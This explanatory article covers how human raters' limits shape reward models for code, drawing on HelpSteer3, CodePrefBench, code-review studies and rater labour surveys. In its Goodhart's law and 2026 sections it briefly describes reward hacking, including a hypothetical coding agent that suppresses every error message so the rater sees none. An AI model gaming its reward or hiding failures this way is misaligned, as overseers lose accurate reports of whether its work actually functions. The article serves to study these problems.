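# How the limits of human raters shape what reward models learn to call better code

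## What does a reward model learn from people comparing code?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After a model has learned to predict text, including source code, developers use RLHF to shape how it responds to requests. The people who judge the answers are *raters*, paid or volunteer. A rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is a *preference label*. Developers use many labels to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer to predict which answers raters would choose. They then train the *policy*, the language model itself, to produce answers that score well.

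The standard method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers for the language model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. A reward model fitted to those rankings scored the language model's answers during reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. The researchers say this procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves. For code, then, "better" initially means what the raters judged to be better.

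### One prompt, two programs

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy's sampling is random, so running it twice produces two different programs. Program A is a few bare lines that sort a copy of the list and return the middle element, or the mean of the two middle elements when the length is even. Program B has a docstring, descriptive variable names and a comment at every step, but it always returns a single element, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it gives 3 instead of 2.5. A rater traces both by eye on the list 3, 1, 2, gets 2 each time, and picks B because it is easier to follow. The dataset records the prompt, the two programs and the rater's choice, but not that B fails on even-length lists.

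Developers train the reward model on thousands of labels like this one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No rater looks at these answers, so the score replaces human judgment during this cycle. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model.

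Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on the method, writes out the quantity that this last stage maximises. In Lambert's *Lecture 2* it is the average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to raise its score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

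### From choices to scores

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), allows the score r to be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives the form in general use:

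P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to choose A or B. Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose A 80% of the time, the score gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. A 95% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.94. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it is still used largely because it worked in early RLHF.

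Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single label the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If eight of ten labels on comparisons of the same kind favour A and two favour B, the average loss is 0.69 when A and B have equal scores. When A scores 1.39 points higher, the loss is 0.22 for each of the eight labels and 1.61 for each of the two, for an average of 0.50. A gap of 3 raises the average to 0.65 because the loss on the two dissenting labels is so large. The average is lowest when the predicted share of labels for A equals the observed share. In practice, ten raters seldom judge the same pair, and the reward model has to generalise from many different pairs. If commented programs beat uncommented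 ones in 80% of otherwise similar comparisons, the model learns to score commented programs about 1.39 points higher.

The loss is computed from two scores, each based on the text of the code, and a record of which text the rater preferred. It doesn't use test results, bug reports or any other measure of whether the code works. If raters prefer the broken median function 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the broken function scores 1.39 points higher, so training will push a reward model that scores the working function higher towards the opposite ranking. The scores reflect correctness only as far as the raters' choices do, though those choices do track correctness to some degree.

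No particular score means "this program runs". Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so only the differences between scores carry information. The labels are also relative, so one of two programs is chosen even if both crash. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

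### True quality, human approval and proxy reward

The median example mixed three separate things. *True quality* is what the model's developers want from code, such as correctness, security and maintainability, as thorough checking would establish it. *Human approval* is what a rater with limited time and information says about the code. The *proxy reward* is the automatic score that training uses as a stand-in for either. Human approval can differ from true quality because the rater may misjudge the code, and the proxy reward can differ from human approval because the reward model may mispredict the rater's judgment.

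These gaps have different remedies. More labels from the same raters, or a larger reward model, will improve predictions of what raters choose. But if the raters systematically miss the even-length case, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will repeat the mistake. A less accurate reward model might score program A higher by accident, and better training on the same labels would then make the policy's code worse.

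The gaps also differ in how easy they are to measure. Developers can test how well a reward model predicts raters by holding some labels out of training and counting how often the model agrees with them. To check whether the raters were right, somebody has to run the programs on unusual inputs, audit them for security holes, or maintain them for a year. That costs far more than a label, which is why developers settled for labels. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes the accuracy of a reward model as "a proxy for a proxy", because the training objective is to classify preferences, while what matters is how good the resulting policy is.

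True quality partly depends on human opinion, though. Whether a function is readable depends on the people who will read it, so a rater's preference may be the best evidence available. The distinction between true quality and raters' preferences matters most for properties that a program has regardless of who looks at it, like returning 2.5.

### Goodhart's law

A score can be fairly accurate when it is only used to describe which answers raters like. Training instead changes the policy to raise the score. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, warned in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) cites the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This covers several different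 failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure M as the goal G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a program that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The best-scoring of a hundred sampled programs probably ranks first partly because the reward model's error happened to favor it.

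The *extremal* variant arises when selection reaches cases so extreme that the old relationship no longer holds. The fitted relationship may have been too simple from the start, or the extreme cases may actually work differently. For example, comments may accompany careful work in ordinary programs, but the raters never compared anything like a program with three lines of comments for every line of code.

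*Causal* failures come from intervening on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal. A programmer who writes error handling has usually considered what could go wrong, but a policy can learn to add the same blocks because they raise its score, without analyzing what could fail.

The *adversarial* variant requires another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's usual example is a supposedly historical story from colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A coding agent rewarded for error-free runs could suppress every error message, so that the rater sees no errors.

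Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of inexact measure avoids the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest variant to correct, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores by their expected error. The two positions are compatible, but discounting has limited use in training. If it shrinks every score by the same proportion, the ranking of programs stays the same, and so does the direction in which training pushes the policy. Discounting changes the ranking only if developers know which kinds of program the reward model scores least reliably. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply and often with little warning, and compares it to extrapolating beyond one's data.

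Goodhart's law, as popularly stated, also doesn't specify how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. On this account, many small scoring errors are fairly benign, but a reward model is dangerous if it gives a few rare, bad programs enormously inflated scores, because hard optimisation will tend to find them.

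### Where people still judge code in 2026

When a machine can check a task's answer, developers can now run the program against tests and reward a pass, without using human raters. Passing tests, like a rater's preference, is a proxy for good code. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says the success of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and code demonstrates how much such verified rewards matter. It adds that they make a more prominent problem of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task as intended.

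People still judge code where no test can settle which answer is better. As Lambert puts it, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer". In programming, that plausibly covers how readable a function is, how clear the explanation around it is, and how to interpret a vague request. Tests and human judgment can both apply to the same answer, since a program may pass every test and still be very hard to maintain. Some products also collect opinions from users, by showing them two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button, and the companies behind these products may use the responses for training or only for evaluation.

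Demand for paid raters seems to have held up. According to Lambert, buyers must book coding work weeks ahead, and a relatively small contract, at about $500,000, might run for six weeks, with much of the early data discarded. It is not known how much the latest systems rely on human labels and how much on labels from other AI models. Default contract terms often forbid buyers to release what they make with the data, and labs normally don't publish their instructions to raters. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a commercial coding model's behavior back to what its raters saw or were told to look for, so the evidence has to come from public datasets and experiments.

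### How NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer3 code labels

The fullest public record of the process for code is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which released 40,476 comparisons, 8,857 of them about code. The coding prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. They cover 14 programming languages, and Python accounts for 38%. For each prompt, the team generated one answer from each of two models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024. Answers to the coding prompts average about 2,100 characters, including the explanation.

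Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and managed the raters, who needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or said that neither response was valid, and they justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. For code, the team also told them to assess whether the snippet had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding style.

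The general guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published in full, rank correctness above clarity and formatting. They also tell raters to choose "much better" either when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. A serious bug can therefore lead to the same rating as a large difference in layout. The guidelines never mention running the code. Some raters may have run it anyway, but the released procedure didn't require them to or record whether they did.

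The team then dropped any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart. It used their rounded average as the label and left ties out of reward-model training. With the most discordant labels removed, agreement on the code portion was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.897 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). The researchers list this filtering among the reasons for the high agreement, so the figure cannot show how often engineers agree about code on first sight. Even when raters all agree, they may have missed the same bug.

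Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on separate portions of the data and tested them on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The coding sections of both test only whether a model can pick the correct program from a pair, so guessing would score about 50%. RM-Bench also sorts its pairs in every subject by style, classing a pair as easy if the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted and hard if the wrong answer is.

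| Training labels | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5% | 54.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Science and mathematics only | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General, science and code together | 69.3% | 66.7% | 92.1% | 71.1% |

The model trained only on comparisons of code was worse at picking correct code than one trained on science and mathematics questions, even though raters had to exclude any task with non-trivial code from the science portion. A shortage of data does not explain this, since the science portion is the smaller of the two. The published JudgeBench scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies a set of roughly 40 pairs, so the twelve-point margin comes to about five pairs and deserves some caution. The drop from 94.0% on easy pairs to 52.2% on hard ones is much more striking.

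Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction to weigh comments and style is responsible, because the benchmarks give no credit for either. They did not test this hypothesis by collecting labels without the instruction. In their interpretation, the raters judged well and the benchmarks measure something narrower than good code. But raters who relied on tidy layout instead of checking the code could have produced similar scores, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

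## How accurately can developers judge code?

Measuring a rater's accuracy requires code whose quality or defects are already known, and the HelpSteer3 pairs don't come with that information. Some researchers pair programs whose quality they can establish with tests or analysis tools, and others plant defects in a program and count how many a reviewer reports. Participants typically spent several minutes on a pair of short programs and often more than half an hour on a longer program, so haste probably explains few of their mistakes.

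### What the text of a program doesn't show

A program has to work on every input it may receive, but a person reading it works through only a handful. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case similar to the invented example of a median function that fails only on even-length lists. One task was to count the lower-case letters with odd character codes in a string. All three developers who judged the two candidate programs overlooked the requirement that the letters be lower-case. In another pair, one program failed only when the input was zero, and the developers had trouble telling the two apart.

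Speed depends partly on code the reader doesn't see. Python's built-in method for counting a substring does the same job as a short hand-written loop, and both pass over the string once, but the built-in method is much faster because it runs optimised C code. Speed can also depend on the data. Liu and colleagues show a program that looks for duplicates in a list and makes wasteful copies as it goes, but stops at the first duplicate. It runs faster than the program they compare it with when a duplicate appears early.

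To judge whether code is secure, a reader has to imagine hostile input and know what the library functions would do with it. Two programs in the study look up a running process by its number. One uses Python's os.popen, which passes the whole command to the operating system's shell, and the other uses subprocess.run, which starts the lookup program directly. If an attacker supplies a shell command in place of the number, the first program may execute it, while the second treats it as meaningless text. The two calls look equally harmless to anyone who doesn't know this difference, and all three developers preferred the program that used os.popen.

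### Eighteen developers and 1,219 known answers

These cases come from CodePrefBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to compare human and automatic judgements of code. It has 1,219 pairs of Python programs in which one program is better on a property that a machine can check. For 660 pairs the property is correctness, and each pair contains a human-written solution and a model's solution that failed at least one of a large set of tests. Another 352 pairs contain a fast program and a slow one, ranked by the number of processor instructions each needs. The last 207 contain a program flagged by a security analyser and a version that GPT-4o repaired, which the analyser then passed. The team left out pairs without a clear winner.

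Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three developers judging each pair. Two-thirds of them had computer science degrees, nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced. They took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, or 23.4 person-minutes for three judgements. Judging correctness took less time (6.8 minutes) than judging efficiency or security (about 9 minutes). At this pace, three judgements on each of the 8,857 code comparisons in HelpSteer3 would take about 3,450 person-hours.

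Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of the three developers as the human answer. They gave it one point if it named the better program, half a point if it was a tie, and nothing if it named the worse one. They published the score and the range that ties account for, and the shares of right, tied and wrong votes follow from those two numbers:

| Property | Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | "High" confidence | "Very high" confidence |
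|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 80.8% | 19.2% |

The paper's headline finding, that 15.1% to 40.3% of tasks "remain unsolved", is 100% minus the score. For security, the 40.3% consists of 3.4% wrong votes plus half of the 73.9% that were ties. Counting half of the ties as unsolved makes sense if a tie stands for a coin toss. But one program in every pair was better, and a developer who calls the two equal has failed to find it. If all ties count as failures, the unsolved share rises to 24.5% for correctness, 30.4% for efficiency and 77.3% for security.

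For a reward model, the difference between a tie and a wrong vote matters more than the score. If a team dropped the ties before training, as NVIDIA did, about 93% of the remaining correctness labels would be right, compared with 87% for security and 78% for efficiency, though few security labels would remain. Ordinary preference data is less clean because raters usually compare answers as a whole. A rater who sees no difference in security will then choose for some other reason, and may pick the vulnerable program by accident.

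Voting also affects the numbers, because the score reflects the majority vote of three developers. Suppose each developer independently picks the correct program 75% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. At least two of the three will then be right on 84% of pairs, so the vote is more accurate than a single developer. Now suppose each developer independently recognises the safer program 30% of the time and otherwise declares a tie. At least two will recognise it on only 21.6% of pairs, so the vote discards many correct judgments. Liu and colleagues don't publish a rule for a three-way split, in which one developer picks each program and the third calls a tie, so the exact share of ties is slightly uncertain.

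Developers never rated their confidence "low" for any property, perhaps partly because the published scale has no level between "low" and "high". Dropping low-confidence labels would therefore have removed nothing from this data. The ratings do carry some information, since developers most often reported "very high" confidence on correctness, where they also did best. According to their notes, they could test correctness by hand but had no comparable check for security or efficiency. However, they reported "very high" confidence more often on security than on efficiency, though they identified the better program far less often on security.

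The best language model judge in the comparison scored 99.5% on the security pairs, so the programs' text contained enough information to identify the version that the analyser preferred. The developers lacked the knowledge to do this, or didn't apply it. However, the analyser is an imperfect authority because it looks for risky patterns without checking whether anyone could exploit them. In one pair, one version uses SHA-1 to compute a digital fingerprint and the other uses the stronger SHA-256, a difference that matters a great deal in some applications and hardly at all in others. Some of the ties may therefore be defensible. On correctness, the developers beat every model, the best of which scored 68.9%, but those models date from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

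The programs in CodePrefBench are short and self-contained, and each pair differs clearly on the property being judged. Raters in a training project often compare two long answers that are both partly wrong. The 84.9% figure for correctness is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how accurately those raters judge it, at least for groups of similar skill.

### How many defects reviewers find

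In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change before it enters the shared code. The reviewer has to notice problems unprompted, without a second version to compare. Experiments on code review therefore measure how many of a program's defects a careful reader detects, which may not be clear when a rater only has to choose between two programs.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in twelve Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Their 29 participants had all worked as professional developers, and could run the programs and a basic set of tests. In the 24 reviews they wrote without assistance, participants found a median of 50% of the planted issues, took a median of 37 minutes, and rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 on average. Most of the planted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code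 or documentation that didn't match the program. Some reviewers may have noticed a few and thought them too minor to report, but two outside developers rated the planted issues as more severe, on average, than the additional ones participants reported.

Detection also varies widely with the kind of fault, even when the underlying mistake is the same. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them working developers, a change of about 140 lines to review. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by code that fails to check user input. One version put the user's text straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a standard textbook attack, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) caught it. The other version accepted a negative number that would benefit the user improperly, and 14 of 66 (21%)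 caught that. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in a corner case, which 76 of the 146 found.

Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. Some had evidently known what to look for but had been thinking about something else. One said, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". *Less is More* (2022) reports a larger effect from asking in advance, with developers told to focus on security eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. Yet attention can't be the whole explanation, because 60 of Braz and colleagues' 146 participants never found their vulnerability, and 45 of those 60 were reviewing the code with the unchecked number. The participants were online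 volunteers rewarded only with a five-dollar donation to charity, so low effort may explain some of the misses, although the researchers removed people who skimmed the task or admitted to not taking it seriously.

### Size and expertise

Longer code demands more of a reviewer's memory, because they have to remember one part while reading another. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied this in an experiment with 50 participants, reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises their work as showing that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

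Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly. The experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022) asked 106 participants to review a change spanning five files, with two unrelated bugs in files of almost equal length, and varied the position of the files. Participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Raters reading a long answer from a coding model could plausibly do the same, checking the first function more carefully than later ones.

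Evidence from real projects only partly supports the advice to keep changes small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 multi-file changes in 182 open-source projects. The odds that reviewers would comment on a given file fell by about 8.7% with each extra file in the change, or by about 60% over ten extra files if that rate held. However, the files least likely to need a later bug fix were in changes of around ten files, while those in very small and very large changes did worse. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. They also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. The study is better evidence about where reviewers look than about what they miss. Both bug-fix results are correlations, and difficult files may attract both comments and bugs. Later bug fixes are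 also a broad measure, since even among files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in one.

Porter and colleagues concluded from an older experiment, described in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. But expertise is not the same as years in the job. Among Tufano and colleagues' participants, who averaged 11 years of programming, additional years had no detectable effect on the chance of finding a planted issue. More experienced participants were more confident, though, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale for every ten years. Braz and colleagues also found no significant effect of years of professional experience. Their reviewers did better if they had reviewed code often in the past year, or if they habitually thought about vulnerabilities when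 writing their own. Both samples are small enough to hide a modest benefit from experience. Still, a labelling company that screens raters by work history, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer3, may be selecting for confidence as much as for skill.

### Agreement and accuracy

Projects that collect preference labels seldom have known answers to check them against, so they usually report how often raters agree with each other instead. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and about 77% among a separate group who produced none of it. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreement between human annotators was similar, approaching 80% on 300 randomly selected samples. None of these figures is specific to code.

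An average can hide wide variation between items. Seven raters in *JudgeProfile* (2026) judged 23 pairs of answers, and their agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers chose 21 of the pairs because language models disagreed about them, so the range shows how much agreement can vary on contested items, not how much it typically varies.

Developers seem to disagree about code more than the filtered HelpSteer3 labels suggest. Liu and colleagues also asked their developers which of two programs they would rather use, on tasks from two other benchmarks. They began with 309 tasks and ended with 145 pairs on which the three judgements did not conflict. The two developers who graded the severity of issues for Tufano and colleagues had a weighted kappa of only 0.315, although they gave opposite extreme grades to just 5% of the issues.

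Low agreement between raters does not necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) collected judgements from 73 annotators on pairs of Python solutions that differ along a single axis, such as how heavily they are commented, with three judgements per pair. Preferring fewer comments is not an error, and on questions like this the aim should be to measure how opinions vary.

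Where a right answer exists, the rate at which two raters agree only loosely limits their accuracy. When they choose different programs, exactly one of them is right, and when they choose the same program, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on a share *a* of the pairs, their average accuracy therefore lies between (1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. An agreement rate of 80% is compatible with any average accuracy from 10% to 90%, and perfect agreement is compatible with any from 0% to 100%.

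Raters can agree completely and still be wrong, as a small hypothetical example shows. Three raters judge ten pairs, each made up of a working program and a faulty one. In six pairs the faulty program crashes on ordinary input, and all three raters reject it. In the other four it fails only on an empty list. None of the raters tries an empty list, and all three choose the faulty program because it is tidier. They agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1, but four of the ten labels are wrong.

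If three raters each choose correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. This is much lower than the other group's agreement, but the three raters' majority vote picks the working program on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of pairs. A project that chose between the two groups by agreement would therefore hire the less accurate one.

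Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes. They have read similar textbooks and tend to try similar inputs, so they will make some of the same mistakes. Filtering by agreement, as NVIDIA did, removes pairs on which raters erred in different directions and keeps those on which they all made the same mistake. This filter would have kept the pair with the unsafe os.popen call, on which all three developers chose the wrong program.

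## How do time limits and pay change the labels?

Tufano and colleagues' reviewers typically spent more than half an hour on a program. Raters on commercial projects often have much less time, and their income can depend on how fast they work. Their employers also need to know who is doing the job properly, but nobody knows the right answer for most pairs. Managers can instead measure how many tasks a rater finishes in an hour or how often the rater agrees with colleagues. They can also mix in check questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers managers already know. A rater can do well on all of these measures without judging code well.

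### Why skimming pays

Paying raters per comparison can reward them for skimming. If a platform paid $10 for each comparison of two programs, a careful rater who spent 20 minutes on each would earn $30 an hour. A rater who skimmed each pair in 6 minutes would earn $100 an hour.

Suppose audits catch one skim in ten. The skimmer then gets caught about once an hour, and if each caught task costs L dollars, hourly earnings fall to 100 − L. Care pays as well as skimming only when L reaches $70. If the platform simply refuses to pay for the caught task, the skimmer loses $10 and still makes $90 an hour. In general, the loss that makes the two equally profitable is

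L = w · (1 − s / k) / c

where w is the pay per task, s and k are the minutes that a skim and a careful review take, and c is the share of skims that audits catch. If audits catch only one skim in fifty, L rises to $350.

Catching more skims is expensive. A check question catches a skimmer only when the skimmer picks the wrong program, and even random guessing picks the right one half the time. If skimming gives the right answer on 80% of pairs, the platform would have to make half of all tasks check questions to catch one skim in ten. Heavy penalties also hurt careful raters, who get some check questions wrong too. If they fail half as often as skimmers do, the break-even loss rises to about $82. At that level, both kinds of rater earn just under $18 an hour, about $12 an hour less than careful raters earned before for the same work.

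Dismissal can easily cost a rater more than $82, but only if the job would otherwise have lasted. In 2025 the outsourcing company GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI, according to a *Wired* report that Deccan Herald relayed. Raters who expect to lose their jobs however well they work have less reason to be careful.

A time limit can change these earnings more than an audit can. If the $10 task expires unpaid after 15 minutes, the careful rater, who needs longer, earns nothing, while the skimmer still makes $100 an hour. Many raters care about more than money, unlike those in this example, but even they can do careful work only if they can afford the lost pay.

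### Guessing what the others will say

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes quality control based on agreement between raters as standard. If agreement affects raters' pay or standing, they have a reason to predict what others will choose.

Suppose a rater gets a $1 bonus for matching the choice of another rater picked at random. The rater has traced two programs and knows that A works and B fails on an empty list, but expects 80% of colleagues to miss the bug and choose B because it is tidier. Choosing A would then earn an average of 20 cents, compared with 80 cents for B. If the bug were obvious enough for 90% of colleagues to notice and choose A, choosing A would earn 90 cents. The bonus therefore encourages raters to report bugs that nearly everyone sees and ignore those that only a careful reader finds. Tracing the code also takes time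 and doesn't help much in predicting the choices of colleagues who haven't traced it.

Agreement scoring can also give a rater a reason to check the code properly if most other raters do, because they will most likely choose the program that works. But a group whose members all judge by appearance is just as stable, since nobody in it gains by being the first to test the code on an empty list.

Check questions avoid this problem if their answers come from running the programs on a thorough set of tests, but not if the answers are only the opinion of an earlier rater or a reviewer, which raters then have to guess. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, includes such a case from a former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The worker was an expert in business whose answers were marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. When people complained,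 managers told them to complete more good tasks to raise their average. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer3, but no public evidence shows that those raters worked under the same rules.

### What raters say about their work

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. For 69% of respondents, the employer set an average estimated time for each task. More than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

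Some workers also lose pay when they exceed the time limit. One, at the contractor Telus, said they had to check long videos in five minutes and got five minutes' pay even if the job took ten. The former Outlier worker said that some tasks expired after a fixed period, such as an hour, and then paid nothing. On other projects, the target was five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. For comparison, Liu and colleagues' developers took nearly eight minutes on a pair of short programs.

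More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skip a task or pass it on because the estimated time is too short, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. Skipping prevents some rushed labels, but it could also mean that the longest programs go mostly to the people most willing to rush. AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't look into who picks up the skipped work.

Unclear rules can be as much of a problem as time limits. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker said raters were expected to be 97% accurate, but the guidelines didn't cover the range of answers they had to rate. Asked about their training, 36% of respondents called it ineffective and 15% called it highly effective. The 87% described in the researchers' summary as "regularly" assigned tasks without adequate training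 includes everyone who didn't answer "never", while 46% said it happens several times a week or more.

Employers can also change what they expect of a rater who doesn't understand a task. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who followed the same advice on code could judge the explanation and layout without assessing the algorithm.

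In October 2026, a communications expert gave the Turkish news site Bianet a similar account of her work on a project for a leading AI lab. Interviewed under the name Victoria, she said that the client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and that workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. The guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. The workforce also tripled, which left so few tasks that her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks combined.

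These accounts come from people who chose to speak. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which both campaign for better conditions, recruited through social media and worker networks, and probably reached more dissatisfied workers than satisfied ones. Their respondents include search raters and content moderators, and earn a median of $15 an hour. Software engineers who judge code may well have better terms. The survey and interviews are good evidence that some raters consider their time limits too short, but they didn't measure labels, so they can't show how many change as a result.

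### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

A rater can also save time by asking a language model which answer is better. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work for using AI in similar ways. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors, both summarised in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that companies had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplied two of the interviewees, said its contracts forbid the practice and it removes anyone it catches.

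These statements don't include a rate of chatbot use, but a 2023 experiment estimated one for a different task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure may not apply to preference labels, because choosing between two programs involves almost none of the typing that a chatbot can take over in summarising. Chatbots have also become much better at judging code since then, which makes them more tempting to use.

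It is also hard to detect raters who use chatbots. The instructions that IBTimes Australia describes tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to look for repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. The first two clues only help when the rater has to write something, and a rater who copies the chatbot's choice but writes the justification unaided leaves neither. That rater can also hide the speed of the work by waiting a few minutes before submitting.

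Labels may not get worse when raters consult a chatbot, at least on security, where the best language model did far better than the developers in Liu and colleagues' study. But the buyer has paid for human opinions and can't tell which labels came from a chatbot. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes, and they will agree with one another more often.

Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Random choices are easier for a project to deal with than a shared habit, because they don't favour any particular kind of program and tend to lower agreement between raters. It is unknown how common either practice is.

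### Experiments on time pressure and fatigue

Experiments in software engineering suggest that hurrying does not always make people judge code less well. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 participants review requirements (descriptions of what a program should do) and write test cases, and compared work done under time pressure with work done without it. Participants got more done per unit of time under pressure, and the researchers found no statistically significant drop in effectiveness. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods could be useful on well-structured, straightforward tasks.

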